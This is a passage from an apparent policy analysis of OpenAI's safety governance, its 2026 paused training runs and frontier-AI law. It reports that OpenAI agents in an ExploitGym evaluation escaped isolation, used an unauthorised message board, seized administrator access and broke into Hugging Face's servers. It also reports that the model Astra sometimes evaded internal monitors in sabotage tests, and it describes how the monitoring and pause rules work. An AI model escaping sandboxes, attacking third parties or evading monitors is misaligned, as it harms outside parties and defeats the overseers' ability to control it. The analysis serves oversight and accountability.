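In safety decisions, directors owe the same duty to the mission on the Foundation's board as on the company's. This reduces the legal conflict, but the same people must also consider the company's revenue, investors and plans to sell shares to the public. If they had supported a launch as company directors, they would have to reverse their position to stop it as committee members. The Foundation's strongest sanction is removing company directors, which would mostly mean removing its own board members from their seats on the company's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take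 annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

Shared directors do learn more about the business than outsiders would. That matters because the committee's members are part-time, and the assessment found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, largely for grant-making and general operations, and had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

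Under the California memorandum, the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, services and access to models that the Foundation reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore insist on a technical team for the committee, and it is partly responsible if the committee has none. The contract covering this support is not public, so the committee may have help that outsiders do not know about.

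The committee has no staff of its own, so it relies heavily on what the company tells it. In 2024, OpenAI planned for company leaders to brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The memorandum entitles Kolter to the information the company's board regularly receives, and to anything else the board receives about safety and security. This right does not cover problems that executives have not told the board about.

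This may have happened before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs weeks earlier, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about them, or whether the committee was involved in the decisions to continue testing. OpenAI responded that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. That is a normal job for such a committee, but a full investigation would also have to cover what the committee knew.

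Warnings could also come from employees. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other internal bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the company's handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. The memorandum does not give employees a protected way to reach the committee. Anthropic's policy at least names people to whom staff can report a suspected breach.

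### A second independent director

OpenAI did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked in October 2025 how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to KPBS. OpenAI has since met one of the critics' main demands. The agreements required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee, and would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* notes that this was about six weeks before the deadline, and that two of the Foundation's 11 directors are now not also directors of the company.

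Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and helped develop a widely used method of training models on human feedback. He is the committee's second technical specialist. But if the other members haven't changed, three of the five members still sit on the company's board. He also keeps a post at the US government's centre for testing AI, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

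Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that rapid progress could lead to a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee does not yet meet that standard because its decisions are confidential.

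The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. It had not done so when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, but the first report was not yet due. The memorandum sets no exact date, but the first year after the restructuring ended in late October. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the report since then. The terms don't require the report to list the committee's decisions, so OpenAI could comply without naming the two delayed models.

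### Who could enforce the agreements

Bonta has the clearest legal route to enforcing the memorandum. His office and the Foundation are the parties to it, neither can end it without the other's written consent, and San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach, so Bonta would have to ask the court for a remedy. Jennings can act for the Foundation's beneficiaries under Delaware law. The Foundation itself can enforce its contract with the company or replace the company's directors. Members of the public and OpenAI's employees are not parties to the memorandum and probably could not sue over a breach.

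The OpenAI Foundation must notify California Attorney General Rob Bonta before it materially changes the committee's authority. The attorneys general cannot simply veto such a change, but the notice would give Bonta time to object or go to court. The Foundation's control of the company also depends on a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. The Foundation would have to notify Bonta at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control.

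California and Delaware both began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena for information about security incidents involving the company's models. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that the Delaware Department of Justice had also subpoenaed the company.

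On 16 November Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not the memorandum. Those laws probably make for an easier case, because the state can point to misleading statements and dangerous tests without having to prove that directors put profit ahead of the mission.

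The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Under the memorandum, Bonta's office was already entitled to quarterly access to senior staff and timely information about OpenAI's operations, but this evidently did not satisfy the state.

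OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's business practices and make it give up profits from practices he considers dangerous. Such an order could apply directly to the testing of unreleased models, whether or not the committee has the power to stop it.

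## OpenAI's paused training runs in August 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI stopped several kinds of work on its most capable models, first because its own AI agents had broken into another company's systems, and then because a new model, Astra, proved unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, had no rule for the break-in, but on one reading it required a halt over Astra. Staff had an early chance to stop the test that led to the break-in but let it run.

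### The alert of 27 June

The attack began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which work through long tasks on their own and use software tools. It switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that got stuck, mostly on these tasks, began looking for the answers elsewhere.

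In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using the message board and moving through the network. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they determined this themselves. If they only gave advice, somebody else made the decision, and OpenAI has not identified that person.

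On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage of an internal software service. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaws they had found. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

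A short interruption before the attack did not help because OpenAI restarted the run too easily. The repairs dealt with known weaknesses in the software, but nobody had worked out why the agents were behaving this way. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for the July response, even though the staff who handled the June alert had found it. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack either, if OpenAI had then restarted it under similar conditions, but it would have given investigators two weeks before the break-in.

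OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to review only events from 7 to 13 July, so the outside review did not cover the June decision.

### From the disclosure to the release of Astra

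Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Three days later, another alert led OpenAI's staff to begin stopping ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July they connected the two incidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more saved version. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model responsible and of models derived from it. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided job by job what could resume.

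The best-known halt was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI said on 18 August that the pause had already ended, but did not give the dates. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the pause covered only some aspects of training, and that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing at the time of the announcement.

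On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was testing, had reached Critical, the framework's highest threshold, in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted network access, and planned to delay the model's release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, which suggests that the government had not ordered it.

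Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack. But on 19 July, agents running on another model from the same family regained administrator access to an OpenAI service. OpenAI says this model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company wanted to check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment from smaller runs first. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

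OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released it on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model at that level (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). At first, OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity use to a small group of testers.

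OpenAI said it restarted training because the new safety and security requirements were in place. It had described those requirements ten days earlier, but in terms too general for outsiders to check whether they had been met. The company set the condition for restarting and judged whether it had met that condition, all while an expensive run was on hold. It kept some smaller experimental runs paused, so it did not treat the requirements as a formality for every run.

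### What the framework requires at the Critical threshold

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) was in force in summer 2026. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It concerns only severe harm, which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Each category has a Critical threshold, and all but the most capable models should fall below it. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

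The framework describes what happens next in two ways. Its table of thresholds requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The main text states that "Critical capabilities require safeguards even during the development of the covered system", but does not mention a halt. METR counted OpenAI among the companies with a condition for halting development. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes the framework as requiring "safeguards even for internal deployment".

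The two passages are compatible if the halt applies until OpenAI has specified its standard, and the duty to have safeguards applies from then on. But this makes the halt fairly weak, because OpenAI could end it by writing the standard, although it would still need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before development continued. If it had written the standard in advance, it would not have had to halt. The 2025 edition lists detailed security controls for High, the threshold below Critical, but none for Critical.

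It is also unclear when the requirement to halt takes effect. The table applies to models that have a Critical capability, while another passage requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach one. OpenAI could not rule out the capability on 7 August and confirmed it by 1 September. If the 7 August finding was enough, then under a strict reading OpenAI had to stop all development of Astra until it had specified the standard. OpenAI instead let work continue if the work met the new security requirements. It could argue that those requirements were the standard and that it had therefore complied. But its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September did not mention the instruction to halt, so outsiders can't tell how OpenAI interpreted it.

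"Further development" has no definition either. It could mean training the same model further, training its successors, or doing any research that uses it.

OpenAI may also ease the requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. OpenAI justified Astra's release by saying the safeguards were sufficient, not by citing a competitor's release.

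### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, makes the decisions, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The group reviews a report on a model's capabilities to determine whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a second report on its safeguards. It can ask for more tests before making a recommendation. The framework requires the group to try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which discourages it from proposing a broad halt.

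Executives can decide without the group, because under the framework it "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms, so a member who often objects may not get another term. The board can reverse leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them.

OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, with some limits for highly sensitive information, so an executive who overrules the group risks colleagues finding out.

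The group also depends on staff who can do the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July, the month of the attack, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

When OpenAI announced the pauses in August, it did not attribute them to the group, to Altman or to the board's committee. It later wrote that its repairs after the attack had gone through its usual safety governance, including the group and the committee. Neither statement makes clear whether either body asked for a halt or only reviewed what executives had already decided.

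### Which halts the framework required

The table lists the main halts separately because OpenAI had different reasons for them and the framework does not apply equally to all of them. The last column is an interpretation of the framework's text, since OpenAI has not published its own interpretation.

| Work stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
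| ExploitGym evaluations | 19–20 July | No date published | No |
| Research model behind most of the attack | By 25 July | No date published | No |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | No date published | After two weeks | Probably not |
| Astra work below the new security requirements | 7 August | Case by case | Yes |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | 28 August | Probably |
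| Release of Astra | Delay announced 7 August | 3 September | Yes, until safeguards were sufficient |

The halts that followed directly from the attack were management's choice. The framework did not require them, even though agents had attacked another company without being told to. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working, the framework requires it to check the evidence and review the safeguards, but not to stop the model in the meantime.

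The two-week pause is harder to classify. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the attack and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it linked this pause to the attack. The framework may have required stronger safeguards for the part of Astra's training that was paused, but it did not require a two-week stop for the other models.

OpenAI had less choice about the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra. Once the company suspected that Astra was at the Critical threshold, it could hardly forecast that a stronger version would fall below it. The framework required adequate safeguards during the stronger version's development, so OpenAI had to wait if it lacked them. Executives still decided what counted as adequate, which gave them considerable control over how long the company waited.

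This is some evidence that a written threshold can affect a training run. OpenAI had defined the Critical level 16 months before it tested Astra, and it acted within a day of finding that it could not rule that level out. But the attack had already made executives cautious, and the public evidence doesn't show whether they would have held the run back without any framework.

### The 30-minute rule

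After the attack, OpenAI wrote a more specific rule for emergencies. Detectors in its monitoring system check a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern.

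If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 27 June the test continued because staff did not think they needed to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty is enough for a pause. The June alert would probably have led to a pause under this rule if it had counted as the most severe kind, because staff had already established that the activity was real.

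The rule still leaves a lot to the judgment of the people on call. It assigns the duty to three teams rather than a named officer, and OpenAI has not published a penalty for ignoring the rule or said who may override it. OpenAI plans to clarify who can pause or end an activity and who can approve resuming it. The second question matters at least as much as the first, given what happened after 7 July.

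Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. OpenAI requires this monitoring for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, use tools. For Astra, the monitoring covers all tool use.

When OpenAI tested the system by replaying records of the July attack, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was a fairly easy test, since OpenAI had been studying the same attack while it improved its monitors. A future model may also be better at avoiding detection. OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra could sometimes evade the company's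 internal monitors during sabotage tasks when testers told it to. If the monitor misses something, nobody is paged and the 30-minute period doesn't start.

A real incident followed on 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The 30-minute rule requires only a pause in the activity concerned, so the company again chose to stop more work, and for longer, than it had to.

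The same report describes a new "Control Room" that can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams do not each have to build their own off switch. OpenAI is also working towards automatic shutdown for severe problems. It proposed a system in guidelines of 29 September that would alert an on-call person and automatically pause the affected run, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An automatic pause would take the decision to stop away from tired or hurried staff, but they or their managers would still decide when to restart.

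### A second framework and a missing revision

In May 2026, OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers fewer activities than the company's Preparedness Framework. Its risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has released externally, and only "in some cases" to internal use, where a model might get around human oversight. But it sets a much lower threshold for harm, a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks.

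The highest cybersecurity tier in the new document repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, but omits the instruction to halt development. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must not deploy the model until it has reduced that risk. The company may approve continued development and internal use if the risk is acceptable. This implies that it could refuse approval when the risk is too high, but the document's rules on mitigation do not explicitly require it to stop training.

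The difference has legal consequences because California penalises large developers that fail to comply with their published frontier frameworks, and OpenAI has designated the newer document as its framework. To enforce the halt in the Preparedness Framework, a regulator would first have to show that the law also covers that document.

OpenAI had expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached it before the update. On 18 August the company promised to revise the framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment. In late September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", and in November it described its newer procedures in a separate publication. The April 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. Both frameworks predate the 30-minute rule, so OpenAI could weaken or drop the rule without revising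 either.

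## What European and American state law already requires

No law in force in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois gives a named person inside an AI company the power to stop a training run. European rules come closest, because companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit not to develop, release or use a model unless they have judged its risks acceptable. The American laws mainly require a company to publish a safety framework and follow it, so they require a halt only if the company has promised one. Earlier bills in California and New York went further, but California's governor vetoed the first, and amendments removed the stricter provisions from the second.

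### Europe's condition for going ahead

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on companies with models that pose "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the Union. A company has these duties if it used at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants it a waiver, according to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026). The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Article 55 of the Act requires the company to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack, but it does not mention stopping a training run or a release.

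The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes in detail how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance by other means, such as comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information.

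A signatory to the Code must define tiers of risk in advance and set criteria for deciding whether the risk from a model is acceptable, with a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again. It can proceed only once a new assessment finds the risk acceptable. The Code's list of responses does not include interrupting a training run, but a company that may not proceed with development has to interrupt any run in progress.

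METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might turn this into a rule. Its imaginary developer sets a tier for models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the developer must have security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the weights, so training would have to wait if that security were late. METR chose the tier and the safeguard only as illustrations. The Code prescribes neither, and a real company could set its tier much higher.

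The company therefore chooses the criteria and makes the first judgement about whether it has met them. The AI Office can dispute both.

It is less clear whether the Act covers models that never leave the company. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, count a model's life from the start of its large pretraining run and require risk assessment from then on. The two are consistent if the company later sells the model in Europe. If it keeps the model for its own researchers, it can argue that the Act never applied. That reading could exempt some of the riskiest work, since some of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

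### Responsibility at each level of management

The Code requires a signatory to assign responsibility for systemic risk throughout the organisation. Under an arrangement the Code accepts as sufficient, a board committee oversees the whole process, and the executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their risk management. Internal or external auditors check whether the system is adequate and report to the board or another independent body.

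Under the Code, the executive who monitors risk must not also run the research or product development that creates it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, is also its chief science officer, so he would probably not qualify, although the company may have given that role to somebody else. Signatories must also fund risk management properly, reward the people who do it for estimating risk correctly, and allow staff to challenge decisions about risk.

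None of these requirements amounts to a veto. The Code does not require the chief executive to obtain the monitoring executive's agreement, even if that executive concludes that a model is too dangerous. However, the Code makes it harder for a company to claim that nobody was responsible.

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office within deadlines that depend on the harm. Kodama and Chen list two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover root causes and corrective measures. A company that files a report may keep running the model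 unless its risk assessment or the AI Office requires it to stop.

### What the AI Office can order

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. Article 93 of the Act lets it require a company to comply, or to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these orders requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

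Article 93 lets a regulator, the European Commission, stop a release, but only in the European market. The company could still sell the model elsewhere and use it to train a successor. An order to reduce risk might also limit further training, although Article 93 does not expressly provide for that. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the company and accept binding commitments instead of imposing measures, so a contested case could take some time.

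The Commission does not appear to have used its power to restrict or withdraw a frontier model in four months of enforcement. The attack on Hugging Face took place about three weeks before enforcement began.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times Europe's figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has raised billions but sells very little could train a frontier model without having to publish a framework.

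California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach ten subjects related to such risks, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security for unreleased weights, and risks from internal use.

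SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively within the company, and the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry out the framework. The law does not require a designated officer, a board committee or a veto. A company could probably comply with a framework that leaves every decision to its chief executive, as long as the framework describes this accurately and the company follows it.

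The duty to follow the framework could lead to a halt. If a large developer has promised in its framework to stop training at a certain threshold and carries on, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not specify whether each day of a forbidden training run counts as a separate violation. It also does not provide for an injunction against the run, so an attorney general who wants a court to order changes has to rely on other laws, as Rob Bonta did when he sued OpenAI in November.

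#### Reports to the state

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of the weights and loss of control count only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

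The Hugging Face attack is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if its agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes. Whether they did is debatable, because breaking through security, as the agents did, is not necessarily deception.

Large developers regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. They could give the state early warning of a dangerous unreleased model, but SB 53 does not give the office power to order the company to stop using it.

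#### Protection for employees

SB 53 gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. An older law protects other employees in California who report a breach.

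A large developer must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates. At least quarterly, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can grant a temporary injunction, which stays in force during an appeal.

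These protections are stronger than those in OpenAI's memorandum with California, and they can help a warning reach directors who have the power to order a halt. However, SB 53 does not require the directors to order a halt or to explain why they did not.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards at that level in case the model deceived its developers or sabotaged their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

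OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, although it had only indirect tests for autonomy. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

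If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI had promised to hold the model back until the safeguards were ready, and state law made that promise binding. OpenAI's defence therefore depended on the meaning of a sentence in its own framework. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still violate the law.

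Bonta does not appear to have sued under SB 53 over the release. A successful case would have led to a fine months after customers got the model, but not to an order under SB 53 to withdraw it. Even so, the dispute gave companies a reason to make fewer promises or to write them more precisely.

### What the earlier bills would have required

California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in August 2024. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would also have had to publish a safety protocol describing when it would use the shutdown, and designate senior personnel to make sure staff followed the protocol.

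SB 1047 would have banned a company from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from weapons, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The ban would have applied whatever the company had promised. It did not cover training, though the company would have had to take reasonable care and its protocol would have had to make compliance a condition of training. The bill did not list circumstances in which a company had to shut everything down.

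Each year the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a statement of compliance, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have assessed how much power the designated staff had. The attorney general could have sought an injunction. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

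Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group to propose a new approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 came out of that work without the shutdown requirement, the designated staff or the ban. It initially kept annual audits, starting in 2030, according to an earlier analysis by the same committee, but the final law does not include them.

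The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to make senior personnel responsible for compliance, but it did not require a shutdown capability (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). It also barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance. A court could have issued an injunction, and fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An earlier State Senate draft had also required annual audits and protected employees who reported dangers.

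Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's. It removed the designated personnel, the injunction and the ban on unreasonably risky deployment, and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The original was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, so the ban may have been in force for about a week before she signed the amendment.

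| Law | Senior staff responsible for compliance | Shutdown capability | Ban on unreasonably risky deployment | Outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Required | Required before training | Yes | Yearly from 2026 | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| RAISE, first version | Required | No | Yes | No | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53 | Not required | No | No | No | $1 million per violation |
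| RAISE as amended | Not required | No | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Auditor assesses their role | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendment to RAISE weakened parts of the law but widened the range of risks that a company has to assess. The original counted harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" and the harm a "probable consequence". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the new text drops both tests. However, a company no longer has to hold back a model because it finds such a risk.

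The bans also had a weakness, because "unreasonable risk" is hard to measure before release, and a company and an attorney general could each find experts to support them. But the company would have had to defend its judgement in court against a standard it had not written, whereas under SB 53 it has to defend only its compliance with its own document.

### New York and Illinois from 2027

The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after it determines that one has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Its framework must describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects as in California. The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) makes the attorney general responsible for enforcing the framework and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the Act. That office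 can make rules, including further reporting requirements. A developer needs the office's agreement for any alternative to quarterly reports on internal use, whereas in California the developer sets a reasonable schedule itself.

RAISE contains one outright ban on development. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's addresses, main owners and three contacts for official inquiries, but no safety information. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. New York will still be unable to penalise a company for training an unreasonably dangerous model unless the company has broken its own framework.

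Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law on 6 July 2026, Dougherty (2026) reported. Its disclosure requirement begins on 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and undergo annual audits begin a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement as the first in American law for large AI developers. The Illinois law also protects employees who report dangers and sets the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as New York's.

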